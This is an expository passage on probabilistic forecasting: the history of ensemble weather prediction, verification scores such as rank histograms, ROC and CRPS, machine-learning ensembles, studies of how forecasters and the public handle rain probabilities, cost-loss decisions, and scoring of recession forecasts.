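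Toth and Kalnay (1995), in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method*, use a simple equation of Lorenz's for the growth of an error *v*, measured as a fraction of the largest size it can reach:

d*v*/d*t* = *av*(1 − *v*)

The error grows exponentially while it is small, then levels off. If small errors double every two days, an initial error of 2% reaches about 25% after eight days and 57% after twelve. Halving the initial error to 1% delays this growth by only about two days, so better observations extend the forecast slowly.

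The two-week limit is an average. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, points out that errors grow much faster from some states of the atmosphere than from others, so even a short forecast occasionally fails badly. A few hours before one of the worst storms in centuries hit southern England in October 1987, for example, British forecasters failed to warn of it.

### Epstein's equations and Leith's sample

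In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), Edward Epstein, who also devised the ranked probability score, proposed a way to calculate the uncertainty of a forecast. He assumed that the laws of the atmosphere were exact but described the starting state by a probability distribution, then worked out how that distribution would change. His approximate method tracked the averages, variances and covariances of the variables. On a small set of equations, it had significantly smaller squared errors than an ordinary forecast.

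The method required too much computation for a real weather model because it had to calculate the variance of every variable and the covariance of every pair. Three variables have six variances and covariances, but a million variables have about 500 billion.

To check his results, Epstein used a simpler Monte Carlo method. He drew starting points at random from the initial distribution, ran the equations from each one, and calculated means and variances from the results. Wilks reread the paper decades later, was surprised to find essentially the method that weather services use today, and concluded that Epstein appeared to have invented ensemble forecasting. In *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, Lewis (2014) presents Epstein's main method as an alternative to Monte Carlo. Both descriptions are fair, since Epstein published the Monte Carlo method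 but did not propose it as the way to make forecasts.

In 1974 Cecil Leith studied the Monte Carlo method as a forecasting technique in its own right, and showed that the average of several runs should beat a single one. Suppose the runs and the actual weather are all independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². A single run has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the run and the weather both vary. The average of *M* runs has an expected squared error of

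(1 + 1/*M*)σ²

The mean of eight runs has an expected squared error of 1.125σ², which achieves seven-eighths of the possible improvement over a single run. Estimating probabilities takes more runs, because an event with a 5% chance will be missing from all eight runs about two-thirds of the time, but from all 50 runs of a larger ensemble only about 8% of the time.

### The first operational systems

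In 1979 Tony Hollingsworth tried the Monte Carlo method at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), adding random errors to the starting state. The errors died out instead of growing, because the model smoothed away small irregularities that did not resemble real weather patterns.

The UK Met Office avoided this problem by starting its runs from successive analyses. From November 1985 it combined seven runs, started 12 hours apart, into probability forecasts for the month ahead. Palmer, who worked on the system, believes it was the first real-time ensemble of its kind. But an ensemble of 30 runs would have needed analyses up to two weeks old, and analyses that old would be useless for forecasting the week ahead.

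Palmer moved to ECMWF, where some colleagues thought an ensemble would take computing power away from improving the single best forecast. Others, following the Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes, wanted to predict how accurate each forecast would be. Palmer thought such predictions would not help enough. In October 1987, a warning that the forecast of a quiet day was unreliable would not have told anyone to expect hurricane-force gusts.

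ECMWF produced its first operational ensemble on 24 November 1992, with 33 runs three times a week. The US National Meteorological Center (NMC) followed on 7 December with a daily ensemble of 14 forecasts. *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center* (Tracton and Kalnay, 1993) explains how NMC did this without a bigger computer. Doubling the model's grid spacing from 105 to 210 km made it run about nine times faster. In 39 test forecasts, switching to the coarser grid after day five had almost no effect on the average pattern for days six to ten. The computer time saved allowed NMC to make five runs a day, and it added runs up to two days old to reach 14.

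### Two ways to choose the starting errors

The two centres chose their starting errors differently. NMC used breeding, a method developed by Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay. The forecaster adds a small arbitrary error to an analysis and runs the model for about a day with and without it. The forecaster then scales the difference between the two runs back to the size of the original error and adds it to the next analysis. After a few days of these cycles, the fastest-growing patterns dominate the difference. NMC both added each bred pattern to the analysis and subtracted it, which gave two starting states.

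ECMWF used singular vectors, the starting errors that grow most over a fixed period, originally two days. If a matrix *A* carries small errors forward over that period, the singular vectors are the eigenvectors of *A*ᵀ*A*.

Breeding and singular vectors pick out different errors in an invented atmosphere with only two variables. Suppose that over two days an error of *a* in the first variable and *b* in the second becomes 1.2*a* + 2*b* in the first and 0.5*b* in the second. If breeding starts with an error entirely in the second variable, after three two-day cycles the error is almost entirely in the first, and it then grows by 20% per cycle. The leading singular vector is an error of about 0.50 in the first variable and 0.87 in the second, which grows 2.4-fold in two days.

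Toth and Kalnay argued that bred errors are more likely than singular vectors to be present in a real analysis, because weather services produce analyses by a similar cycle, in which errors grow during a short forecast and new observations then reduce them. Breeding also takes much less computation. Palmer replied that breeding shrinks errors of all scales equally, whereas observations reduce large-scale errors far more than those too small for the observing network to detect. Singular vectors typically start at small scales and spread to larger ones, as Palmer expected real errors to do.

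Neither method accounted for faults in the model itself. The runs in ECMWF's early ensembles were too similar to one another by day seven outside the tropics, and by day three within them. Larger starting errors would have corrected the spread at day seven but made the first few days look too uncertain. Palmer and Martin Miller instead added random changes to the model's estimates of processes too small for its grid, such as convection. A later version of this scheme extended the skill of probability forecasts in the tropics by about four days.

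### From a set of runs to a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to take the share of runs in which the event happens. On 10 March 1993, ten of NMC's 14 forecasts pointed to a major storm on the US east coast four days later, which gives a probability of 71%. The storm became known as the Blizzard of '93. But the first reliability diagrams suggested that probabilities calculated this way were too extreme. In an earlier NMC experiment with nine runs and 34 cases, likely events happened less often than forecast, and unlikely ones more often.

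Forecasters can use past forecasts to correct both the bias and the spread. Suppose three runs predict 18, 20 and 22°C, and similar runs have been 0.5°C too cold on average. The forecaster first adds 0.5°C to each value, then replaces each with a bell curve, whose width comes from past errors, and averages the three curves. If each curve has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the chance of more than 23°C is 14%, whereas counting the original runs would have given 0%.

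This method is a form of Bayesian model averaging. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) applies it to ECMWF's 50-run ensemble to forecast temperature and pressure at German airports.

### The rank histogram

Ensembles also required new checks. Ten runs, ordered from coldest to warmest, leave eleven slots for the observed temperature: one below all the runs, nine between neighbouring runs, and one above all the runs. If the runs and the observation come from the same distribution, the observation is equally likely to fall in any slot, so over many forecasts each slot should collect about 9% of the observations. A rank histogram shows the actual counts as bars. Its counterpart for density forecasts is the PIT histogram.

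Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, explain the common shapes. A U means the observation falls in the outer slots too often, so the runs are too similar. If ten runs vary only half as much as they should, about 46% of observations will fall outside all of them, instead of 18%. A dome means the runs vary too much. A slope indicates bias. If the runs are too cold, for example, the observation falls in the upper slots too often, and the bars rise to the right.

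Forecasts can be faulty even when their histogram is flat. In 2001 the American meteorologist Thomas Hamill constructed an example in which every forecast was wrong. A third were half a standard deviation too high, a third were half a standard deviation too low, and a third had the right centre but 30% too much spread. The histograms of the first two groups sloped in opposite directions and combined into a shallow U, which the dome-shaped histogram of the third group filled in. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024), Pic, Dombry and colleagues note that the histogram should also be flat within separate groups of forecasts, such as those issued in similar weather. Checking this would reveal the faults in Hamill's example if the groups matched its three kinds of error.

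An ensemble can also pass the test without containing any information about this year's weather. If a forecaster replaced the ten runs with temperatures on the same date in ten randomly chosen years, the histogram would be flat in a stable climate. Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger (1999), in *A Strategy for Verification of Weather Element Forecasts from an Ensemble Prediction*, warned that rank histograms do not measure accuracy, since ranks picked at random would give a better result than real observations.

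### Spread and error

Leith's formula provides another check. In a good ensemble of *M* runs, the average squared error of the ensemble mean should be (1 + 1/*M*) times the average variance of the runs. With ten runs, the typical error should be about 5% larger than the typical spread.

Palmer used this check to defend singular vectors. In 2016 the spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its error over the northern hemisphere. The UK and US ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, had errors larger than their spread. Those systems differed in other ways too, so a test within ECMWF's own ensemble is more convincing. Without singular vectors, its runs also became too similar. The test shows that ECMWF needed the extra variation, but it does not show that singular vectors resemble the real errors in an analysis.

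The spread should also be larger on days when the error is likely to be larger. In 40 daily forecasts from May and June 1992, Toth and Kalnay found a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 between spread and error in the northern hemisphere from day three onwards. In the southern hemisphere the correlation was statistically significant only on days two and nine. But even a perfect ensemble may not have a high correlation, because a very uncertain forecast can turn out to be right by luck. Grouping many forecasts by their spread and comparing the average errors of the groups is more informative.

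### Relative operating characteristic

The relative operating characteristic, or ROC, measures how well forecasts separate occasions when an event happens from those when it does not. It uses the hit rate and false alarm rate that Peirce compared in 1884. A probability forecast has a different pair of rates for each probability at which a user might decide to act. For the Philadelphia forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead, some of the pairs are:

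| Act if the chance of rain is at least | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 4% |
| 30% | 72% | 11% |
| 10% | 92% | 37% |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at a series of thresholds. With a ten-run ensemble, the thresholds can be at least one run with rain, at least two, and so on. A categorical forecast gives a single point on the same diagram.

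The area under the curve is 0.5 for forecasts that do not separate wet periods from dry ones at all, and 1 for forecasts that separate them perfectly. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wet period had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting as half. For Philadelphia, the area was 0.88 at 12 to 24 hours and 0.72 at 36 to 48 hours.

The ROC curve does not reveal bias. If Philadelphia's forecasters had halved every probability, the curve would have been the same, because the forecasts would have stayed in the same order. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, therefore recommends using the ROC alongside a reliability diagram. He also warns against carelessly pooling forecasts from places with different climates. A forecaster who always gives 5% in a desert and 60% in a rainforest will get an area under the curve well above 0.5 when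 the two are pooled, even though the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another in either place.

### Scoring a small ensemble

The CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every threshold, has a convenient form for ensembles. It is the average distance between the runs and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of runs:

CRPS = mean|*x* − *y*| − ½ mean|*x* − *x*′|

Suppose three runs give 18, 20 and 22°C, and the observed temperature is 21°C. The runs differ from the observation by 3, 1 and 1°C, an average of 1.67°C. The nine ordered pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself, differ by 0°C three times, 2°C four times and 4°C twice, an average of 1.78°C. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the first average minus half the second, or 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78°C. A single forecast of 20°C, the average of the runs, would have scored 1°C.

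This version penalises an ensemble for being small. Even if the runs come from the right distribution, the expected score of *M* runs is (1 + 1/*M*) times that of an unlimited number. The penalty is 33% for three runs, 10% for ten and 2% for 50. To remove it, the analyst leaves out the pairs that match a run with itself. In the remaining six pairs, the two runs are 2.67°C apart on average. Half of that is 1.33°C, so the corrected score is 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33°C.

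The corrected score estimates how well a very large ensemble of the same kind would do, so it suits comparing a 10-run test with a 50-run system. The uncorrected score is better for judging the three runs as a forecast that someone has to use.

### What ensembles gained over single runs

Toth and Kalnay's 1992 trial compared the average of ten runs with a single run of the same model. They measured the correlation between forecast and observed departures from the normal weather pattern. By day nine, averaging had raised this correlation by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the region. If a useful forecast needs a correlation of at least 0.5, averaging extended the useful range by about a day, to eight days in the northern hemisphere and seven in the southern hemisphere and tropics.

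Doubling the model's resolution took about as much computing as the ten runs. It had improved the correlation at day five by slightly less than 0.02 over 32 months, and averaging improved it by substantially more. Averaging also smooths the forecast map, which can improve the score by itself. But when Toth and Kalnay smoothed each forecast by the amount that suited it best, the ensemble mean kept more than 60% of its advantage.

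The results were less impressive in NMC's first operational system. In early checks, a simple average of all 14 forecasts was only about as good as the latest single run, partly because some of the runs were two days old. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1996), Molteni, Buizza and colleagues reported that ECMWF's first ensembles performed well overall, especially in the summer and autumn of 1993, but produced some poor winter forecasts over Europe when the westerly winds split around a stationary high.

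These comparisons mostly concern the ensemble mean, which leaves out much of the information in an ensemble. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a perfect ensemble has an expected CRPS 29% lower than the best possible single forecast. Barkmeijer and colleagues report that over the first 20 years of ECMWF's ensemble, its skill rose faster than that of ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast.

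### Ensembles trained on a score

Machine-learning models now produce ensembles with much less computation. They learn from decades of past analyses how the weather changes, so they do not need to solve the equations of motion for each forecast. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) reviewed eight leading models from 2022 to 2024 and found that the papers describing them all reported root mean squared error. Training a model to minimise squared error makes its forecasts too smooth. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a blurred average of the two paths.

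Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2024, avoids this by generating separate possible futures. It starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible weather map for 12 hours ahead, so different noise produces a different run. GenCast had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

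Price and colleagues used the CRPS to test GenCast, but not to train it. At ECMWF, Simon Lang and colleagues trained the ensemble version of the centre's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) by adjusting the model to lower its CRPS on past weather. Because the score is proper, the model gets its best average score when its runs have the right spread.

The correction for small ensembles can give a perfect score to an ensemble with one badly wrong run. If two runs give 21°C, the third gives 30°C and the observation is 21°C, the average distance from the observation is 3°C. Half the average distance between different runs is also 3°C, so the corrected score is a perfect 0. It would still be 0 if the third run gave 100°C. Lang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in a small part of the uncorrected score. ECMWF began running the AIFS ensemble operationally in July 2025 and reported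 improvements of up to 20% over its physics-based ensemble.

In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced a 31-run AI ensemble and a combined ensemble that adds 31 runs from its physics-based system. In early tests, the AI ensemble extended the useful range of forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physics-based one, and the combined ensemble did better than either.

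Google DeepMind also used the CRPS to train its tropical cyclone model. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model had predicted storm paths that season up to 30% more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day forecasts, and had roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength. However, errors in a single predicted path do not show whether the model's probabilities for places along the coast were reliable.

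### Weather in more than one place

Dodson and Dutta object that the usual scores evaluate forecasts for each place and time separately. Suppose two ensembles both give each of two neighbouring towns a 50% chance of heavy rain. In the first, half the runs have heavy rain in both towns and the rest have it in neither. In the second, heavy rain in one town is independent of heavy rain in the other. Both ensembles get the same CRPS at each town, but the chance of heavy rain in both towns is 50% in the first and 25% in the second. An emergency service with enough pumps for only one town needs to know which chance is right.

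Statistical correction can damage these links if the forecaster corrects each town separately. Ensemble copula coupling repairs them by putting the corrected values back in the order of the original runs. If run 7 was the wettest in both towns before the correction, it still is afterwards. This helps only if the original runs had realistic links between places.

The network behind Google DeepMind's cyclone model has links of this kind built in, because each run uses one small set of random numbers for the whole globe, which makes it hard for the network to vary neighbouring places independently. Ferran Alet and colleagues, who developed the network, found that it learned realistic spatial patterns even though its training score treated each place separately.

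Other researchers have used a different score, the variogram score, which compares the forecast and observed differences between pairs of places. If heavy rain counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the expected difference between the two towns is 0 in the ensemble with linked rain and 0.5 in the other. If both towns then get heavy rain, the observed difference is 0 and the squared errors are 0 and 0.25, so the ensemble with linked rain scores better. But adding 5°C to a temperature forecast everywhere would leave all the differences, and therefore the score, unchanged. Pic and colleagues therefore recommend using several scores that test different features of a forecast.

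Dodson and Dutta proposed the signature kernel score, which treats the weather over several days as a continuous path and compares whole forecast paths with the observed one. They proved that it is strictly proper under certain conditions and used it to train a small model, which beat climatology for up to 15 time steps. Climatology is easier to beat than ECMWF's ensemble, so the result shows that training on whole paths is feasible but does not yet show that it produces better forecasts than training on the CRPS.

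## Experiments on forecasters and the public

Researchers used experiments to study how forecasters arrived at a probability and what listeners took it to mean, which archives of past forecasts do not show. Between August 1972 and March 1973, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler ran three experiments with working forecasters in four offices of the US National Weather Service. Murphy and other researchers later tested how well the public understood the forecasts.

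### Probabilities for temperature

The national programme of 1965 gave probabilities only for rain. For temperature, the Weather Service still issued a single value, or occasionally a range such as 63 to 67°F, without saying how likely the temperature was to fall inside it. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) describe an experiment in which four Denver forecasters, with an average of 26 years' experience, attached probabilities to such ranges.

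Two of the forecasters chose temperature ranges to match fixed probabilities. They first named a temperature that the day's high or low was equally likely to be above or below. They then split the temperatures below it into two equally likely parts, split the outer part again in the same way, and did the same for the temperatures above. These five judgements produced one range with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature and another with a 75% chance. The other two forecasters stated probabilities for ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their middle estimate.

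| Range | Forecasts | Stated probability | Temperature fell inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to have a 50% chance | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Chosen to have a 75% chance | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| 5°F wide | 122 | 60% (average) | 46% |
| 9°F wide | 122 | 80% (average) | 66% |

With 132 forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically miss each target by about four percentage points, so the first two results are very good. The ranges were also informative, averaging 6.2°F and 11.7°F wide, less than half the width of ranges based on the previous five years of Denver temperatures. But the forecasters hardly widened them for forecasts further ahead. For temperatures about 24 hours away, the 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 39% of the time and the 75% ranges 67% of the time.

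The forecasters who used fixed widths were clearly overconfident. Their 5°F forecasts had a worse Brier score than ranges of the same width based on climate records (0.23 against 0.15), but the comparison is unfair. According to the records, the climate-based ranges had only about a 23% chance of containing the temperature, and good Brier scores are easier to get for events that seldom happen.

Different people used the two methods, so those who fixed the probability and chose the range may have done better because of their ability rather than the method. Murphy and Winkler urged caution about results from only four people, but thought the results showed that probability forecasts of temperature were feasible. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973), they added that even the fixed-width forecasts were less overconfident than those in many earlier experiments,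 where most participants had no expertise in the subject.

### Rain at one place and rain somewhere

The St. Louis experiment tested whether forecasters could distinguish the chance of rain at a point from the chance of rain anywhere in the area. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) analyses 771 sets of forecasts that 14 forecasters made between November 1972 and March 1973. Each set covered a 12-hour period and included the chance of rain at each of five gauges, the average chance across 20 gauges in the metropolitan area, and the chance of rain at one or more of the 20.

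The point forecasts were accurate. The average forecast probability across the 20 gauges was about 23%, almost exactly the observed frequency. The forecasters gave all five gauges the same probability in 80% of the sets, which was reasonable because the five were all wet or all dry in 87.5% of the periods.

The area forecasts were too low, averaging 24%, while rain fell on at least one of the 20 gauges in 33% of the periods. In 59 sets of forecasts, the forecaster gave rain somewhere in the area a lower probability than rain at one particular gauge inside it, which is logically inconsistent. In another 689 sets the two probabilities were equal, which makes sense only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that gauge.

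Edward Epstein's 1966 formula, which relates the two probabilities to the size of the rain patches, indicates roughly how large the difference between them should have been. The observed frequencies of 23% and 33% correspond to patches about 16 times the size of the forecast area. The forecasters' averages of 23% and 24% would require patches hundreds of times the size of that area. The comparison is rough because patch size varies from day to day, but it suggests that the forecasters barely distinguished the two probabilities.

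The distinction matters most in showery weather. If each patch of rain covers a quarter of the area, a 30% chance of rain at any one point means a 96% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Someone who mistakes that 30% for the chance of rain somewhere in the area would conclude that the chance at their own house is only 4%. The builder with the unfinished roof would then leave it uncovered, because 4% is below the builder's threshold of 12.5%.

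Many forecasters did not use the official definition themselves. Winkler and Murphy report that only 40% of the nearly 700 Weather Service forecasters who answered a 1972 survey preferred it. Another 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and 15% preferred the expected share of the area that would get wet.

The St. Louis results also help explain why routine rain forecasts are so reliable. The same forecasters, using the same weather maps, were well calibrated for the probability they issued every working day but badly calibrated for the area probability, which they seldom stated. This suggests that practice matters, which could not be tested with the Philadelphia archive. The evidence is not conclusive, because the area probability may simply be harder to judge. Winkler and Murphy suggested testing whether feedback would improve these forecasts.

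### A second opinion from the computer

The third experiment measured how much forecasters changed their forecasts after seeing model output statistics (MOS), which are computer-generated rain probabilities. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle took part from December 1972 to March 1973. They first wrote down a probability after studying all the other information, then looked at the MOS figure and gave a final forecast.

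The forecasters moved on average only about a fifth of the way towards MOS when the two figures differed, and the scores hardly changed. For example, a forecaster who first said 30% and then saw a MOS figure of 80% would typically settle on about 40%.

Forecasters who knew the local weather had some reason to trust their own judgement. MOS on its own scored slightly better than they did in Great Falls but worse in Seattle, where its average forecast was 43% and theirs was 35%. Murphy and Winkler note that local features such as mountains strongly affect rain in these places, and that the early MOS formulas did not handle this well. The experiment's design also limited the influence of MOS, because the forecasters saw it only after considering everything else. In normal work they could have looked at it first and started from its figure.

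The results are consistent with the later archives, in which forecasters still did better than MOS at short range. The experiment recorded forecasts before and after forecasters saw MOS, so it could also measure the influence of MOS directly, which is not possible with an archive of final forecasts.

### What people think "30%" means

Soon after the national programme began, critics argued that the Weather Service should drop the percentages because the public did not understand them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, pointed out that a listener could misunderstand either the probability or the event it refers to. If people were confused about the event, replacing "30%" with "a chance of rain" would not help.

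In one study, 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, answered a questionnaire about precipitation forecasts. Asked what a 30% forecast meant, 39% correctly chose a 30% chance of rain at any one point, while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Only 28% gave the correct meaning of the verbal forecast "precipitation is likely today", though the difference between 28% and 39% was not statistically significant.

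The respondents understood the probabilities much better, with 90% choosing the right meaning of an 80% forecast. The question was easy for half of them, because the right answer repeated "80% chance of precipitation". For the other half, the right answer was worded as "20% chance of no precipitation", and 87% of them chose it. Two-thirds of all respondents found a numerical forecast more useful than the alternatives.

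The students in Eugene could not represent the American public, let alone people in countries where probability forecasts were new or unknown. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002. Respondents chose among three meanings of a 30% chance of rain: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, or rain in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "days", the meaning closest to the official one. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular choice was "time". One young woman in Athens expressed the idea as "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

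The survey gives only limited support to the meteorologist Anders Persson's view that Americans were comfortable with rain percentages because they were familiar with them. Amsterdam had received probability forecasts since 1975, but its residents did not understand them better than people in cities with less experience. Across all five cities, the correlation between choosing "days" and the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts was 0.2.

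Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed the forecasts for not specifying the class of events the percentage refers to. Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. On its website, the Dutch weather service described chances of 30–70% as "possible" and also as rain "in some places", which mixes probability with coverage. The Italian town of Sirmione warned on its website that 70% does not mean rain for 70% of the time or in 70% of the region, but then defined the figure as the chance of rain somewhere in the region, the same mistake that most people made in Eugene.

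Saying "on 30% of days like tomorrow" would rule out the idea that rain is certain and only its duration or extent is in doubt. But it would not tell people whether the rain has to fall at their house or just somewhere in the city. A complete explanation would be that on three in ten days like tomorrow, it will rain where you are.

Later American surveys found similar levels of understanding. *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) describes research by psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues, who found that only about half the population knew what a 20% chance of rain meant. Many thought it meant rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. More recently, YouGov asked Americans about a forecast of "Precipitation: 80%". It counted 63% of the answers as correct, while 15% of respondents thought 80% of their area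 would get rain. Among people aged 65 and over, 88% were right, compared with 41% of those under 30.

These percentages do not show whether understanding has improved, because the questions offered different wrong answers. YouGov's correct answer was an 80% probability of rain "tomorrow in your area", which could mean at one place or anywhere in the area. Someone who held the misunderstanding most common in Eugene could have chosen it. The "days" answer in the five-city survey is ambiguous in the same way, so the two-thirds of New York respondents who chose it may include many who would have been wrong on the Eugene questionnaire.

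### When a probability justifies action

To judge whether people use a forecast well, researchers need a standard of good use. The usual one is the cost–loss model. A user can pay a cost *C* for protection that prevents all damage, or take the risk of a loss *L*. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

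*p* > *C*/*L*

The builder's threshold of 12.5% comes from this rule, with a cost of $100 and a loss of $800.

Wilks uses the model to compare three kinds of forecast. In his hypothetical example, it rains on 30% of days and the forecaster gives perfectly reliable probabilities in steps of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the forecasts are:

| Chance of rain | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
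|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 290 | 160 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

If the builder knows only the climatological chance of 30%, which is above the threshold, the best policy is to cover the roof every day, at a cost of $100,000.

Now suppose the same forecaster has to say "rain" or "dry", and says "rain" when the chance is at least 50%. The builder covers the roof on 300 days, for $30,000. But rain falls on 88 of the "dry" days and does $70,400 of damage, so the total is $100,400. The categorical forecast is slightly worse than no forecast, even though the forecaster knows far more about each day's weather than the climate records show.

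With the probabilities, the builder covers the roof whenever the chance of rain is 20% or more. Covering it on 550 days costs $55,000, and rain on 16 of the other days does $12,800 of damage, for a total of $67,800. The saving comes entirely from the 250 days with a 20%, 30% or 40% chance of rain, which were forecast as "dry" in the categorical version.

Other users would get different results from the same forecasts. If protection still costs $100 but the damage varies, the totals are:

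| Damage from rain | Threshold | Climatology | "Rain" or "dry" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 12.5% | $100,000 | $100,400 | $67,800 |
| $200 | 50% | $60,000 | $47,600 | $47,600 |
| $125 | 80% | $37,500 | $41,000 | $36,375 |

The categorical forecast is as good as the probabilities only for a user whose threshold matches the forecaster's. Wilks notes that unless categorical forecasts are never wrong, some users would do better to rely on climatology. Reliable probabilities can't leave a user worse off than climatology, on average, if the user follows the rule of acting when the probability exceeds their threshold.

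The rule assumes that users care only about their average costs and that each decision is separate from the next. Someone whom a single loss would ruin should protect at a lower probability. When decisions affect each other, the threshold can rise. Suppose a fruit grower has a $10,000 crop, protection costs $1,000 a night, and frost is possible on two nights. On the second night the threshold is 10%. But if the grower expects to need protection that night, a crop that survives the first night will cost another $1,000 to keep. Saving it on the first night is worth only $9,000, so the threshold that night is 1,000/9,000, or about 11%.

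More realistic problems need a computer. Wilks describes a model for irrigating a lettuce crop over 62 days, in which the chance of rain that justifies delaying irrigation depends on the soil moisture, the growth of the plants and the next day's forecast. A grower who heard only a percentage on the radio could not work out this threshold.

### Do probabilities improve decisions?

The model shows what an ideal user could gain, but real users may misread the forecast or choose a poor threshold. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who chose "days" gave an average of 56%, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". These differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations between "days" and "time" and 0.25 between "days" and "region". Many people who misunderstood the definition would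 therefore act much like those who understood it.

This is more reassuring for decisions about umbrellas than for costly ones. A threshold of 56% makes sense for someone who thinks carrying an umbrella is a little more than half as bad as getting wet. The builder has to act at a much lower probability, where a mistaken definition could easily change the decision. Another limitation is that the survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did.

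Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested decisions more directly in 2012. Participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. Some saw only a single forecast of the night's lowest temperature, while others also saw a numerical estimate of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty estimate made better decisions overall, both when salting was worthwhile and when it was not, and trusted the forecasts more.

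Such an experiment can show that the probabilities caused the improvement, because the groups differ only in what they see. The decision is also unusually easy to analyse. Participants know exactly what salt and ice will cost them, whereas few people have put a monetary value on avoiding rain at a picnic. They also can't consult neighbours or look at the sky. But a short experiment gives people little time to learn, whereas the chef who listened to Radio Berkshire's road forecasts had years.

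Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, report that about half of the 689 forecasters in the 1972 survey were influenced by how they thought the public interpreted their probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a definite "rain" or "dry", and others towards climatology. The Denver forecasters had less reason to do this, since their temperature ranges were for the experiment, not the public. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60% but announces 80% so that people take notice. A builder who would cover the roof at 60% is unaffected, but someone who takes precautions only at 70% or above will pay for protection that the forecaster's real opinion did not justify.

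## Scoring forecasts of recession

In the late 1980s economists began to score probability forecasts of recession with meteorologists' methods, but they had far fewer outcomes to score them against. A recession is a broad and lasting fall in economic activity. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each recession began and ended, usually long afterwards.

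### Turning an index into a probability

The US Department of Commerce used to publish a monthly index of leading indicators, which combined series that tend to turn down before the rest of the economy, such as building permits and share prices. Many forecasters applied a rule of thumb to it, such as expecting a recession after three monthly falls in a row. An early NBER paper, *Forecasting with the Index of Leading Indicators*, concluded that the index was valuable for predicting turning points if forecasters smoothed it to reduce false signals.

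Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, turned the index into probabilities instead of yes-or-no signals. They used a recursion that the economist Salih Neftçi had introduced in 1982, which updates the probability of a downturn each month. Suppose *p* is last month's probability that the turn has already come, and *c* is the chance that an expansion ends in any given month. Before looking at the new figure, the forecaster raises the probability to

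*q* = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

If the latest change in the index is *L* times as likely after a turn as before one, the new probability is

*qL*/(*qL* + 1 − *q*)

For example, suppose last month's probability of a downturn was 5%, expansions have a 2% chance of ending each month, and the index falls by an amount four times as likely in a downturn as in an expansion. The probability rises to 23%. A second such fall takes it to 56% and a third to 84%. If the second month's change is instead four times as likely in an expansion, the probability drops to 7%. Anas and Nguiffo-Boyom applied the method to the euro zone in *A New Indicator Based on Neftçi's Approach for Predicting Turning Points* and thought it suited decisions that can wait for more evidence.

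Diebold and Rudebusch mainly used the Brier score on its original scale of 0 to 2, which economists call the quadratic probability score (QPS). They also used two measures of bias, and *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* (Galbraith and van Norden, 2008) describes both. The "local squared bias" is the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition. The "global squared bias" is twice the squared difference between the average forecast and the overall frequency of the event. If the forecasts average 20% and the event happens 14% of the time, it is 2 × 0.06², or about 0.007.

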